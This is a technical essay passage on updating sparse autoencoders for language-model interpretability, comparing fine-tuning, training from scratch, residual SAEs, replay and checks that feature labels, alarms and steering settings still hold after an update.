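Fine-tuning an SAE on new data doesn't change old features that the new data never activates, because the reconstruction error on a token gives no gradient to features that are inactive on that token. A feature for German poetry that is never active on medical notes will stay in the dictionary however long the SAE is fine-tuned on those notes, taking up a slot that an SAE trained from scratch would have used for something else.

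How much capacity a new dictionary would add depends on how many of the old SAE's features are idle on the new data. The maintainer can run the old SAE on a few million tokens of new text and count the features that never activate. If 5% are idle, a new dictionary would add little capacity. If 60% are idle, a dictionary of 32,768 features effectively has about 13,000, and the maintainer should either train a new one or reset the idle features before fine-tuning. Features that activate occasionally are less of a problem because they receive some gradient and can change.

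The objection about sparsity is weaker, because the maintainer can change the penalty or the target L0 during fine-tuning. Dictionary size is harder to change. Adding features to an old SAE means training the new ones from random values, and removing features means choosing which ones to lose. A maintainer who needs a very different dictionary size, or a newer SAE design, has a good reason to train from scratch. But a better dictionary size doesn't explain the medical result, because O'Neill and colleagues used the same sizes as Gemma Scope.

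Whether training from scratch removes a flaw depends on the flaw's cause. One common flaw is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a more general one. A feature for antibiotics might stay inactive on "penicillin" because a separate penicillin feature already covers it. Another is feature splitting, in which one concept is spread over several narrower features. O'Neill and colleagues link both to the sparsity penalty. If they are right, a new SAE trained with the same penalty will develop the same kinds of flaws, although in different features. They argue that specialised training reduces splitting and absorption, but none of their reported metrics directly measures either.

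Very narrow training text could make feature splitting worse. An SAE with more features than the subject has concepts can lower its loss by using the extra features for particular combinations of concepts. A specialised SAE may therefore need a smaller dictionary than the general SAE it replaces.

### The warm-start penalty

Research on ordinary neural networks offers another argument for starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained image classifiers on half of a dataset until they stopped improving, then continued on all of it. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of classifiers on the full dataset from random weights. Their deep networks reached equally high accuracy on the training images either way, but the warm-started ones did worse on new images. These are the accuracies on held-out images with the Adam optimiser:

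| Classifier and dataset | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

Logistic regression was hardly affected because it has a single best solution that training can reach from any starting point. For ResNet-18, a standard deep network for images, some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch.

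Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each new round of training, every weight θ changes to

θ ← λθ + p

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and p is a small random value. They found that a warm-started network had much larger gradients on new images than on ones it had already learned, so the new images dominated training. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident about everything, which brings the two closer together. In an experiment that added 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as starting from scratch and trained much faster.

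They also tried warm starts with a different second dataset, which is closer to updating an interpretability tool. The warm start often helped when there was little new data, but beyond some amount, which was hard to predict, training from scratch gave better results. When the two datasets had little in common, training from scratch was sometimes better with any amount of data.

Later research disagrees about how common the penalty is. In *DASH*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2024) attribute it mainly to memorised noise, and shrink some weights more than others, depending on their direction, to remove the noise and keep what is useful. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) found that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) narrowed the gap without closing it. But *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* (NeurIPS 2025) found no loss of accuracy on new data under standard training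 schemes that include augmentation, and extended the result to fine-tuning pretrained models. The results may differ because the *Slow and Steady* experiment used wrong labels in the first stage, which gave the networks errors to memorise.

A related problem, loss of plasticity, appears when a network learns many tasks in a row. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, distinguish it from the penalty that Ash and Adams found. A network that has lost plasticity has trouble reducing its loss even on the training data. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reported severe loss of plasticity over thousands of tasks and found that Adam made it worse.

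One cause is that weights tend to grow during training. With Adam, the step size is roughly the learning rate η regardless of the size of the weights, so the relative change is about η / ‖θ‖, and doubling the length of the weights halves it. Lyle and colleagues improved the accuracy of warm-started image classifiers on new data by keeping the length of the weights fixed and periodically raising the learning rate again.

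### Whether the penalty applies to SAEs

Ash and Adams trained their classifiers on the same images hundreds of times, with labels to fit, so the classifiers could memorise the data. An SAE is usually trained on each activation only once, and its target is the activation itself, so it has no mislabelled examples to learn. SAEs also typically leave 10 to 30% of the variance in their training data unexplained, so familiar text still produces a useful gradient.

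I would therefore expect a small penalty in a normal warm start on fresh text.

The risk is higher when the maintainer has little text and repeats it. Muhamed and colleagues trained an SAE repeatedly on 9,200 tokens of physics papers, and it got worse on physics questions in another format, which looks much like memorisation.

Loss of plasticity doesn't require labels or repeated data, so it could affect SAEs more easily. *FIRE* (2026) lists its usual signs, including growing weights and units that have stopped activating. In an SAE, those units are the idle features described above. SAE training often fixes the length of each decoder direction at 1, but encoder weights can still grow. A team that fine-tunes the same SAE for successive model versions should record the number of idle features and the length of the encoder weights at each update.

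Small, frequent updates may be safer than rare, large ones. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the data change gradually. Its experiments did not involve SAEs, but successive versions of a model are often similar enough for the comparison to be reasonable.

The SAE experiments covered so far don't measure the penalty directly, though two come close. Google DeepMind's comparison included runs with matched training steps, but it was noisy. On Pythia-160M, the median warm-started SAE fell about 3% short of the available improvement, which could be a penalty or the result of training on half as many tokens. Both results suggest any penalty is small in these settings.

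Shrink and perturb is a risky precaution for an SAE. Shrinking a classifier's weights mostly preserves its decisions, because these depend on which output is largest, but an SAE has to reproduce the activation's length. In an SAE without offsets or thresholds, multiplying the encoder and decoder weights by 0.6 multiplies the reconstruction by 0.36. If the SAE was perfect before, its squared error would then be 41% of the activation's squared length. In a JumpReLU SAE, shrinking the encoder without lowering the thresholds would also switch many features off. The random values added to the weights would change the directions of features, including those whose labels the maintainer wants to keep.

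### When to start again

Training from scratch makes most sense when little of the old dictionary is useful on the new text, either because a large share of its features are idle or because reconstruction fails as badly as it did on the Python version of Gemma. It also makes sense when the maintainer needs a different width or design and nobody depends on the old labels. Training from scratch requires enough new text, however. Koriagin and colleagues needed 80 to 160 million unique activations for a large dictionary, so with only 5 million tokens a warm start is almost certainly better.

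In less obvious cases, the maintainer can compare the two options at equal compute by training a warm-started SAE and a new one on the same text, with the same width, design and target L0, for 5, 20 and 80 million tokens. Each length needs its own run so that the learning rate can decay properly. Each starting point also needs its own learning rate, because one that suits random weights may damage a trained dictionary. On the GPU assumed earlier, these six runs would take about eight hours for the Mistral example, compared with 30 for a full run from scratch.

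The maintainer should then test every SAE on held-out new text, using the same tests as for the old tool. Repeating the new SAE's runs with another random seed is worthwhile because SAEs that differ only in seed learn partly different features.

The new SAE will almost certainly be worse at 5 million tokens, so the trend matters more than the first result. If it overtakes the warm-started SAE by 80 million, training from scratch is the better choice for anyone who can train on at least that many tokens. If it is still behind but catching up quickly, finding the crossover will require longer runs of both SAEs. If both stop improving and the new one is clearly better, the old weights are limiting the warm-started SAE. Resetting that SAE's idle features and repeating the run would show whether a lack of free features is the cause.

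## Limiting the loss on the original data

An SAE can improve on new text while getting worse on the text it was originally trained on. This matters only if the team still uses the SAE on the original kind of text. A team that adapts an SAE to medical notes but still runs it on ordinary web pages needs to know how much less accurate it has become on those pages. The fine-tuning experiments described so far provide little evidence on this. Muhamed and colleagues, for example, tested their physics SAEs on research papers and on instructions, but both were about physics.

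### How an SAE forgets

When all the fine-tuning text is new, the loss depends only on that text, so training will make any change that lowers the loss, even if it worsens the reconstruction of the original text.

Some weights affect every token, such as the offset b_dec, which the decoder adds to each reconstruction. If the average activation on the new text differs from the old average, fine-tuning moves b_dec towards the new average. Suppose b_dec moves by a vector δ and everything else stays the same. If the old SAE's errors on the original text average out to zero, the mean squared error there rises by ‖δ‖². When ‖δ‖² equals 5% of the variance of the original activations, the forgetting is 5 percentage points, even though no feature has changed.

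Each feature has its own threshold and encoder offset, but these also apply to all text. If a feature responds weakly on the new text, fine-tuning may lower its threshold so that it activates there. The feature will then also activate on tokens in the original text where it used to stay off, which raises L0 and adds unwanted directions to the reconstruction.

Features that are active on both the original and the new data can change meaning during fine-tuning. For example, a feature might respond to the word "resolution" on web pages, whether they are about screens or New Year's Eve. If the tool is fine-tuned on United Nations debates, every update to this feature comes from diplomatic resolutions, so its direction moves towards that sense. The content it adds on a page about screens will then be partly wrong.

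A feature that never activates on the new text gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it should survive. But many SAEs also have an auxiliary loss for idle features. In the version from Gao and colleagues, this loss trains features that haven't activated for a long time, typically 10 million tokens, to reconstruct what the other features miss. A long run on medical notes could therefore turn the German poetry feature from the previous section into a medical one, which helps on the new text but destroys the old feature. A maintainer who still needs the SAE to work on the original text should switch the auxiliary loss off, or apply it only to features that are idle on both texts. A run of 5 million tokens would usually end before this loss had any effect.

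### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, the maintainer sets aside a sample of the original text that neither training run has used and runs the old and the updated SAE on it. Both evaluations need the same code, scaling and rule for dropping very large activations.

The comparison has to include L0 as well as explained variance. If the old SAE activated 50 features per token and the updated one activates 80, the updated SAE may explain as much variance on the original text and still be a worse tool, because there are more features to interpret for each activation.

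For SAEs with thresholds, the maintainer can also multiply all the thresholds by a common factor, chosen so that L0 on the original text returns to its old value, and then compute explained variance again. This takes no training. If it recovers most of the lost explained variance, the directions still fit the original text and only the thresholds need to change, so the maintainer can store one set of thresholds for each kind of text.

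A small loss on these measures doesn't prove that the old features have survived. When Korznikov and colleagues spliced their partly random SAEs into the language models, the version whose decoder directions had stayed near their random starting values closely matched fully trained SAEs on prediction loss, and sometimes beat them.

### Full fine-tuning on a billion tokens

*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed measurements of forgetting in SAEs. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication. Koriagin and co-author Balagansky later worked on the study of how many unique activations an SAE needs.

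The team trained an SAE on layer 24 of Qwen-2.5-7B using educational web pages, which are the general text in the results below. They then adapted it to UN debates, chemistry texts and Russian web pages, one at a time. Every method trained on 1 billion tokens per domain, and every method that enlarged the dictionary added 1,024 features. The table gives explained variance, with L0 in brackets. Each "general" column shows the result on general text after adaptation to the domain on its left.

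| Method | UN debates | General | Chemistry | General | Russian | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old SAE | 0.695 (56) | 0.719 (50) | 0.571 (47) | 0.719 (50) | 0.455 (57) | 0.719 (50) |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.850 (50) | 0.515 (81) | 0.837 (50) | 0.448 (95) | 0.829 (50) | 0.517 (66) |
| Residual SAE | 0.774 (61) | 0.719 (50) | 0.716 (52) | 0.719 (50) | 0.725 (62) | 0.719 (50) |
| Added features, old ones frozen | 0.774 (64) | 0.716 (52) | 0.726 (56) | 0.714 (52) | 0.741 (71) | 0.708 (52) |
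| Stitching | 0.703 (57) | 0.719 (50) | 0.590 (49) | 0.715 (50) | 0.505 (60) | 0.702 (50) |

Some of these values differ by up to 0.002 between the paper's tables, which have no error bars, so the smallest differences mean little.

Full fine-tuning gave by far the best results on each new domain, with fewer active features than the residual SAE, but performance on general text fell by 20 to 27 percentage points. After the update to UN debates, the SAE lost more on general text (20 points) than it gained on the debates (under 16). The drop on general text depended little on how unfamiliar the new text was. The old SAE did far better on UN debates than on Russian, yet adapting it to either caused about the same drop.

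The thresholds used in testing may account for part of this damage. Koriagin and colleagues trained with batch TopK, which keeps the largest feature values across a whole batch, so the number of features varies by token but averages k. For testing, they replaced this rule with fixed thresholds set on each SAE's training text. For a fully fine-tuned SAE, that text would be the new domain, where its L0 is exactly 50 in all three cases. On general text, the same thresholds leave an average of 66 to 95 features active per token. Setting the thresholds on general text would have shown how much of the forgetting came from calibration, but the paper doesn't report this test.

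Koriagin and colleagues also do not describe filtering out very large activations, which are common in Qwen-2.5-7B. If their evaluation included tokens with such activations, a few of them could explain much of the drop.

The length of the run probably matters more than either. One billion tokens is 200 times as many as in the Mistral update, which gives a fully fine-tuned SAE more time to move away from its old weights. A smaller experiment, *domain specific saes*, suggests that short runs do much less damage. It fine-tuned a general SAE for Gemma 2B on textbooks from a single school or college subject, using 1 to 10 million tokens per subject. The fine-tuned SAE's features activated on general web text almost exactly as often as before, because the encoder weights had hardly moved.

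The experiment didn't measure reconstruction on general text, and the decoder directions changed somewhat more than the encoder, so the SAE may have forgotten some of what it had learned. Still, it improved on the textbooks without much change in when its features activate. A drop of 20 points therefore seems unlikely for a run of 5 million tokens, and a maintainer can check with little effort by testing saved checkpoints on both general text and the textbooks.

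The model card *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* describes another, weaker case, with a training length between these two. Its developers trained SAEs for all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B on 50 million tokens of code, then continued on 60 million more. They report that reconstruction of "thinking text" got worse, from −8.5% to −16%, on a measure that the card doesn't define. The card describes all the training text as coding material, so the result is more about a related kind of text than about the original data.

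### Residual SAEs

Koriagin and colleagues propose the residual SAE, which they call SAE Boost, as a way to cover a new domain without touching the old features. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the frozen old SAE on activations from the new text and compute its error, e = x − x̂.
2. Train a small second SAE to predict that error. Its encoder reads the original activation x, and its decoder produces an estimate ê. The loss is the usual one, ‖e − ê‖² plus a sparsity penalty.
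3. When using the tool, add the two outputs, x̂ + ê.

The second SAE has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing unless one of its features is active. This avoids the first cause of forgetting described above. In the experiments, it had 1,024 features, with an average of five active per token. Its features were rarely active on general text, so explained variance and L0 stayed the same there.

The two SAEs can also be combined into a single dictionary. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) prove in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that adding the outputs of several SAEs is the same as placing their features side by side in one decoder. Because the residual encoder reads x directly, its rows can be stacked below those of the old encoder, and the result works like any other SAE with thresholds. If the old dictionary has 32,768 features, the combined one would be about 3% wider. The old features keep their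 numbers and labels, and deleting the new ones restores the old SAE exactly.

On Russian, the residual SAE raised the explained variance on Qwen from 0.455 to 0.725 and cut the model's loss with the reconstruction in place from 4.716 to 2.060. The typical probability of the correct next token rose from under 1% to about 13%. The paper doesn't report the model's loss without the reconstruction, so we can't tell how much loss the reconstruction still added. In six other languages, explained variance started between 0.348 (Japanese) and 0.568 (Dutch) and ended between 0.695 and 0.748, each time with five more active features.

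The method also worked with a public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, although the gain on Russian was much smaller, from 0.657 to 0.713, because the old SAE had missed less. On general text, the additions changed explained variance by no more than 0.004 on either model.

The new features seem meaningful. A language model was given only a feature's description and had to pick out the texts that activate the feature. Its average score was 0.75 for the residual SAE's chemistry features and 0.67 for a sample of the old SAE's features. The test used chemistry texts for the chemistry features and web pages for the old ones, so some of the difference may come from the texts.

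The textbook experiment supports this finding. Its author and a colleague rated 100 features from a residual SAE and 100 from a small SAE trained from scratch on the same college mathematics textbooks, without knowing which was which. The residual features were more specific to mathematics on average, and a comparison on biology gave similar results. The raters also marked features they found especially good, 22 from the residual SAEs and seven from those trained from scratch. This is probably because the frozen SAE already covers grammar and other common patterns, so the new features can represent the subject. However, the residual SAEs had slightly worse prediction loss than both the fine-tuned SAEs and those trained from scratch.

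That comparison matters because Koriagin and colleagues did not include an SAE trained from scratch on each domain. Their results show how a residual SAE compares with other ways of adapting an old one, but not how far it falls short of a new one. Gadgil and colleagues provide some support for the general approach. They trained SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by those before it, and found that together they reconstructed activations better than a single SAE with the same number of features and similar sparsity. However, they trained all the SAEs on the same collection of text, so they did not test the approach on a change of domain.

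### What limits a residual SAE

The residual SAE did much worse than full fine-tuning on each new domain. Allowing it more active features hardly helped:

| Residual features per token in training | UN debates | General text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.774 (61) | 0.719 (50) |
| 10 | 0.781 (66) | 0.719 (52) |
| 20 | 0.788 (76) | 0.719 (56) |
| 50 | 0.798 (106) | 0.721 (72) |

Even with 106 active features in total, the combination explained less of the variance on UN debates than the fully fine-tuned SAE did with 50. Probably either the residual SAE's 1,024 features were too few, or the old features fit the debates badly and could not adjust. Testing a wider residual SAE would help show which, but Koriagin and colleagues kept the width fixed.

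Before training a residual SAE, a maintainer can use the linear test that O'Neill and colleagues used on their medical SAEs to help judge whether it would be useful. If a linear map from the new activations predicts much of the old SAE's error on held-out text, a residual SAE probably has something to learn. If it predicts very little, more features may not remove the remaining error.

Residual SAEs also need a lot of training. Koriagin and colleagues found that residual SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31%. If that is a relative change, like the other percentages in the paper, explained variance would fall from 0.719 to about 0.50, slightly below the 0.515 of the fully fine-tuned SAE. Features that are not yet specific to the domain also activate on ordinary text and add irrelevant directions. This interference became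 negligible after about 200 million tokens, although a caption in the same paper gives the critical amount as 50 million.

Freezing the original dictionary doesn't guarantee that the combined tool will work as well as before on the original data. With only 5 million tokens of new text, a residual SAE may harm performance on the original text more than a short fine-tuning run would. The maintainer can avoid this by using the new features only on text from the new domain. Otherwise, the maintainer should check results on held-out text from both domains before ending training, because results on the new domain can be good before performance on the original text has recovered.

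A team can attach several residual SAEs at once. With all three attached, explained variance on general text was still between 0.712 and 0.715, and the results on the three domains fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. But Koriagin and colleagues trained each one separately on the old SAE's error, so two of them may learn the same missing direction. If both activate, their sum overshoots, and the error can be as large as before with the opposite sign. This seems most likely for closely related domains, such as Russian and Polish. Training the SAEs in sequence, as Gadgil and colleagues did, would avoid the problem, but each new SAE would then depend on all the earlier ones.

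All of these experiments tested new text on the same model. If a developer retrains the model and many old directions shift slightly, the error will be spread over many features, and five extra features per token can't correct it. Fine-tuning the whole dictionary seems better suited to that case, though nobody has published a comparison of the two methods.

### Extending the dictionary

Another option is to add new features to the old SAE itself, freeze everything else, and train on the original activations. Koriagin and colleagues tried initializing the new features randomly and as copies of the features most active on the new domain. Random initialization did slightly better on UN debates.

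In a JumpReLU SAE, this is nearly the same as a residual SAE. The old features' values don't depend on the new ones, so the old part of the reconstruction is fixed and the new features can only reduce the error it leaves. The methods differ under TopK and batch TopK, where old and new features compete for a limited number of active places. A new feature with a large value can displace an old one, even though the old one's weights haven't changed. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that this competition caused the small losses on general text.

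Extending the dictionary and adding a residual SAE give similar results on a single domain. The extended dictionary beat the residual SAE by 1.0 point on chemistry and 1.6 on Russian, but used four and nine more features per token, respectively. On UN debates, a residual SAE trained with ten features per token reached 0.781 with an L0 of 66, while the extended dictionary reached 0.774 with an L0 of 64. The gap widens when one tool has to cover several domains. With features for all three domains, the extended dictionary's explained variance on general text fell to between 0.701 and 0.708, and its L0 on Russian rose to 81, compared with 66 for the three residual SAEs. A residual SAE is the safer choice for a TopK dictionary, but with thresholds a maintainer can use whichever method the training code supports.

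### Stitching

Stitching transfers features from one SAE to another. Bussmann and Leask developed it in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* to compare small and large SAEs for the same model. They distinguish novel features, which carry information that the small SAE lacks, from reconstruction features, which more sparsely represent information it already has. Adding the novel features to the small SAE improves it.

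Koriagin and colleagues adapted the idea to new data. They fine-tuned a full copy of the old SAE on the new domain, ranked its features by how far their directions had moved, and inserted the 1,024 that had moved most into the original SAE. This kept general performance almost intact but improved performance on the new domains only a little. Explained variance rose by less than one point on UN debates, by two on chemistry and by five on Russian. When they inserted features from all three domains at once, the SAE did worse on UN debates and chemistry than with no adaptation.

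The distinction between novel and reconstruction features offers an explanation. A feature that has moved during fine-tuning is usually a revised version of an old one. If the original is still in the dictionary, both may activate on the same token and add nearly the same direction twice. The textbook experiment supports this, since its fine-tuned features were so similar to the old ones that they had the same strongest examples and therefore the same interpretations. The fine-tuned features had also adapted to one another and to a new offset, but stitching carries over only 1,024 features and not the offset. Stitching takes as much compute as full fine-tuning and gives worse results than the residual SAE on every new domain tested, so there is little reason to use it for an update.

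### Mixing old text into the new

Full fine-tuning forgets because the original text is absent from the loss. The direct remedy, often called replay, is to put some of it back:

L = (1 − m) L_new + m L_old

L_new and L_old are the ordinary SAE losses on the new and original text, and m is the fraction of each batch that comes from the original text. If the model has also changed and the old one has been retired, the activations on the original text should come from the new model.

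Replay adds little computation to a short run. With m = 0.2, an update on 5 million new tokens needs another 1.25 million old ones. The original activations don't need to be stored, because the model can recompute them from the text. Developers of public SAEs usually name their training text, so outsiders can often obtain a suitable sample.

The choice of m should start from how people will use the tool. If half of its use will be on the original text, m = 0.5 weights both texts equally. A smaller share of original text may be enough, since the old dictionary already fits that text and only has to keep doing so. Short runs at 10%, 25% and 50% would show which share to use for a given SAE.

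A small random sample of old text will miss most rare features, just as a small sample of new text does. If people rely on particular features, the maintainer should select old text that activates them.

There is little direct evidence on how well replay works for SAEs. Koriagin and colleagues compared their residual SAE with fine-tuning runs of different lengths and data mixtures. They report that the residual SAE came closest to the ideal of high explained variance on both kinds of text, but they show this in a graph without listing the values. Measuring closeness to the ideal also gives both kinds of text equal weight, so one of the mixed runs could still be better for someone who works mainly in the new domain. The clear advantage of the residual SAE is that it needs no general text for training.

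Mixing can also begin with the SAE's initial training. According to the textbook experiment's author, researchers at Anthropic trained an SAE on the usual pretraining text plus text from a domain of interest. This avoids forgetting because the SAE learns from both kinds of text together, but it requires knowing the domain in advance.

Another approach from research on forgetting in other neural networks is to add a penalty for moving away from the old weights:

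L = L_new + μ ‖θ − θ_old‖²

Here θ is the SAE's weights, θ_old is their values before the update, and μ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the weights near those values. No published study seems to have tested this penalty on SAEs or examined replay in detail. The penalty needs no old text, but it treats all weights alike, even though a small change to the offset affects every token, while an idle feature can change a lot without affecting any. A short run with a low learning rate also keeps the weights near their old values and is simpler, so it makes sense to try that first.

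### Choosing by how the tool will be used

Whether forgetting is worth accepting depends on how much of the tool's use falls in the new domain. Let s be that share. With the results for UN debates, the average explained variance is

full fine-tuning: 0.850 s + 0.515 (1 − s)

residual SAE: 0.774 s + 0.719 (1 − s)

The two are equal when 0.076 s = 0.204 (1 − s), which gives s ≈ 0.73. The fully fine-tuned SAE does better only if more than about 73% of use is on UN debates. The same calculation gives thresholds of 69% for chemistry and 66% for Russian.

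| Share of use on UN debates | Old SAE | Full fine-tuning | Residual SAE | Old and fine-tuned SAE, each on its own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.713 | 0.599 | 0.733 | 0.752 |
| 50% | 0.707 | 0.683 | 0.747 | 0.785 |
| 75% | 0.701 | 0.766 | 0.760 | 0.817 |
| 90% | 0.697 | 0.817 | 0.769 | 0.837 |

The two SAEs also differ in L0. On UN debates, the fully fine-tuned SAE uses 50 features per token and the residual SAE uses 61. On general text, they use 81 and 50. At the break-even point, both average about 58, so neither is sparser overall. But on general text, someone reading features by hand would have 31 more to read per token with the fully fine-tuned SAE, and its reconstruction is also worse.

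The 73% threshold applies to this SAE after 1 billion tokens. Suppose a shorter run reached 0.80 on UN debates and kept 0.70 on general text (invented figures). It would outperform the residual SAE once UN debates made up 42% of use. Each maintainer therefore has to calculate the threshold from their own measurements.

The last column of the table shows that keeping two SAEs beats both single tools at every share if each text goes to the right SAE. Sending a UN debate to the old SAE makes the result 0.155 worse, and sending general text to the fine-tuned one makes it 0.204 worse, so with use split evenly, the pair stays ahead of the residual SAE until about 21% of texts go to the wrong SAE. When the model has changed rather than the data, texts don't need sorting because the user knows which model is running. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes this arrangement for the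 Gemma 3 base and chat models.

Two SAEs take twice the storage, and both need labels. They also make the two kinds of text harder to compare, since feature 512 may no longer mean the same thing in both SAEs. For a maintainer who wants to count how often a concept appears in UN debates and on web pages, the residual SAE is the better choice despite its higher error, because it applies the same frozen features to both.

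## Checking what the features mean after an update

Most people who use an SAE work with individual features. They label feature 512, show it on a dashboard, set an alarm for when it activates, or steer the model by adding the feature's direction to the model's activations. All of these uses identify the feature by its number. Suppose an update swapped features 512 and 9,000, along with their encoder weights, thresholds and decoder directions. Every reconstruction metric would stay the same, but an alarm on feature 512 would now respond to the wrong concept.

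Reconstruction quality also stabilizes long before the features do. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. The reconstructions were already very close at 25 million tokens. Yet for one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, strictly matched a feature from the 500-million-token run. More training data didn't reliably improve the scores of automatic labels, so a good average label score can't show that the features have stabilized.

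The maintainer therefore has to check the features directly. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least compute and use their results to decide which features need the remaining checks.

### Matching directions

The first check compares decoder directions. For a feature with direction d_i in the old dictionary, the maximum cosine similarity is

m_i = max over j of (d_i · d′_j) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d′_j‖)

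where d′_j is the direction of feature j in the updated dictionary. After a warm start, the maintainer should also compute s_i, the similarity between d_i and the direction that now has the same number.

If s_i is close to 1, the feature still adds nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. If s_i is low but m_i is high, a feature with a different number now has nearly the old direction, and the label may have to move to it. If both are low, no single feature in the new dictionary has a direction close to the old one, and the maintainer should withdraw the label until someone has looked at the feature. The team should also remove the labels from any features it reset before fine-tuning, whatever their s_i and m_i.

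Researchers often count a similarity of 0.7 or more as a match. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.7 is far higher than chance would produce. But at 0.7, about half of the old direction's squared length (1 − 0.7² = 0.51) has no counterpart in the new one, so a stricter threshold is better for features that important alarms depend on.

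Several old features can have the same best match. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, but it takes much more compute. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the two methods gave nearly identical sets of matched features. Computing every cosine similarity between two dictionaries of 131,072 features takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, or less than two seconds on the GPU assumed earlier.

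A matching decoder direction doesn't guarantee matching encoder weights, because fine-tuning can change one and barely affect the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) therefore compares both sets of weights and counts a feature as shared only if the encoder and decoder comparisons both match it to the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7.

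If the model has changed, a low similarity is harder to interpret, because the new model may represent the same concept in a slightly different direction. A low similarity is then a reason to examine the feature more closely, but not enough to discard its label.

### Comparing activations on fixed text

The next check shows whether a feature still responds to the same things. The maintainer keeps a fixed collection of text, runs the old and updated tools on it, and records each feature's value at every token. If the model has changed too, the maintainer should run the old tool on the old model and the updated tool on the new one. This check is also useful when nobody has retrained the SAE, because the refusal experiment on Gemma 2 suggested that chat training can change when a feature activates.

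Comparing only the strongest examples can miss a serious change. Suppose a feature was active on 1,000 tokens before the update and is now active on those and 4,000 more. Its 20 strongest examples may be identical, but an alarm that goes off whenever the feature is active will go off five times as often. Of the tokens on which either version is active, both are active on only 20%. The maintainer should record this overlap along with the correlation between the two versions' activation values.

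Low overlap has several possible causes. If the feature is active on many more tokens but its values on the old tokens still correlate strongly with those from before the update, its threshold has probably fallen. If the feature no longer activates, the fixed text may contain too few examples of it, so rare features need to be checked on text chosen to include them. The most serious failure is a feature that activates about as often as before but on different tokens, because its old label is probably wrong.

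### Scoring the old labels again

A label is a prediction about where a feature will activate, so the maintainer can test it. Paulo and Belrose used much the same test as the one for the residual SAE's chemistry features, with 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that didn't. SAEs with 32,768 features scored 0.72 on average, while guessing would score about 0.5.

After an update, it helps to score each old label three times:

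| What the label has to predict | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|
| Old feature on old text | The label was never good |
| Updated feature on old text | The update changed the feature |
| Updated feature on new text | The label doesn't cover what the feature does on the new text |

The last two scores can differ a lot. For the "resolution" feature from the previous section, a label about screens might still work on web pages but fail on United Nations debates. The feature may have responded to diplomatic resolutions all along, but the old text contained none. In that case the label needs rewriting, but the update didn't damage the feature.

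Small changes in one feature's score mean little. If the score is the share of correct answers on 200 passages, a score of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a drop to 0.66 could easily be chance. An average drop of the same size across 1,000 labels would be clear evidence of a problem. No published study seems to have rescored an SAE's old labels after an update, so nobody knows what share of them usually becomes inaccurate.

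A good score also doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the resulting features still had labels with high scores. Very few of those features reappeared when they retrained the SAE from a different random start.

### Repeating the interventions

Steering settings and alarms depend on the size of a feature's activations as well as its meaning. If an alarm goes off when a feature's value exceeds 5, and the update lowers all of the feature's values by 20%, the alarm will miss tokens that used to score between 5 and 6.25, even though the feature's direction and label are still accurate. The maintainer should run the alarm on examples with known answers and reset the threshold. Similarly, if the new model's activation vectors are 50% longer, adding the same steering vector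 has a third less effect relative to their length.

To check a steering setting, the maintainer applies it to a fixed set of prompts before and after the update and compares the model's answers. As a control, the maintainer also adds a random feature's direction at the same strength. If the old effect remains but is weaker, the strength probably needs adjusting. If the answers become incoherent or change in an unrelated way, the setting is no longer usable. Someone who removes a behaviour by setting features to zero should also check whether the same features are still enough, because the updated dictionary may spread the concept over more features.

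### What changes with the random seed alone

An SAE trained from scratch would differ from the old one even if the text and the model stayed the same. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. On one of Llama 3 8B's feedforward blocks, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. On Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 features shared 42%. When they compared nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The shared fraction was smaller for larger SAEs and rose with longer training.

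Gerasimov and colleagues got a more favourable result when they trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another SAE. Roughly half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth of them reappeared in 5% or fewer. These figures aren't directly comparable with the ones for Llama and Pythia, because the models and layers differ and this study compared only decoder directions. Even with longer training, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

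Feature stability also depends on the SAE's design. With an L1 penalty instead of TopK, only 0.3% of the features on GPT-2 were unstable and 81% were stable. But the L1 SAE explained less of the variance than the TopK SAE (83% versus 89%) at a similar number of active features.

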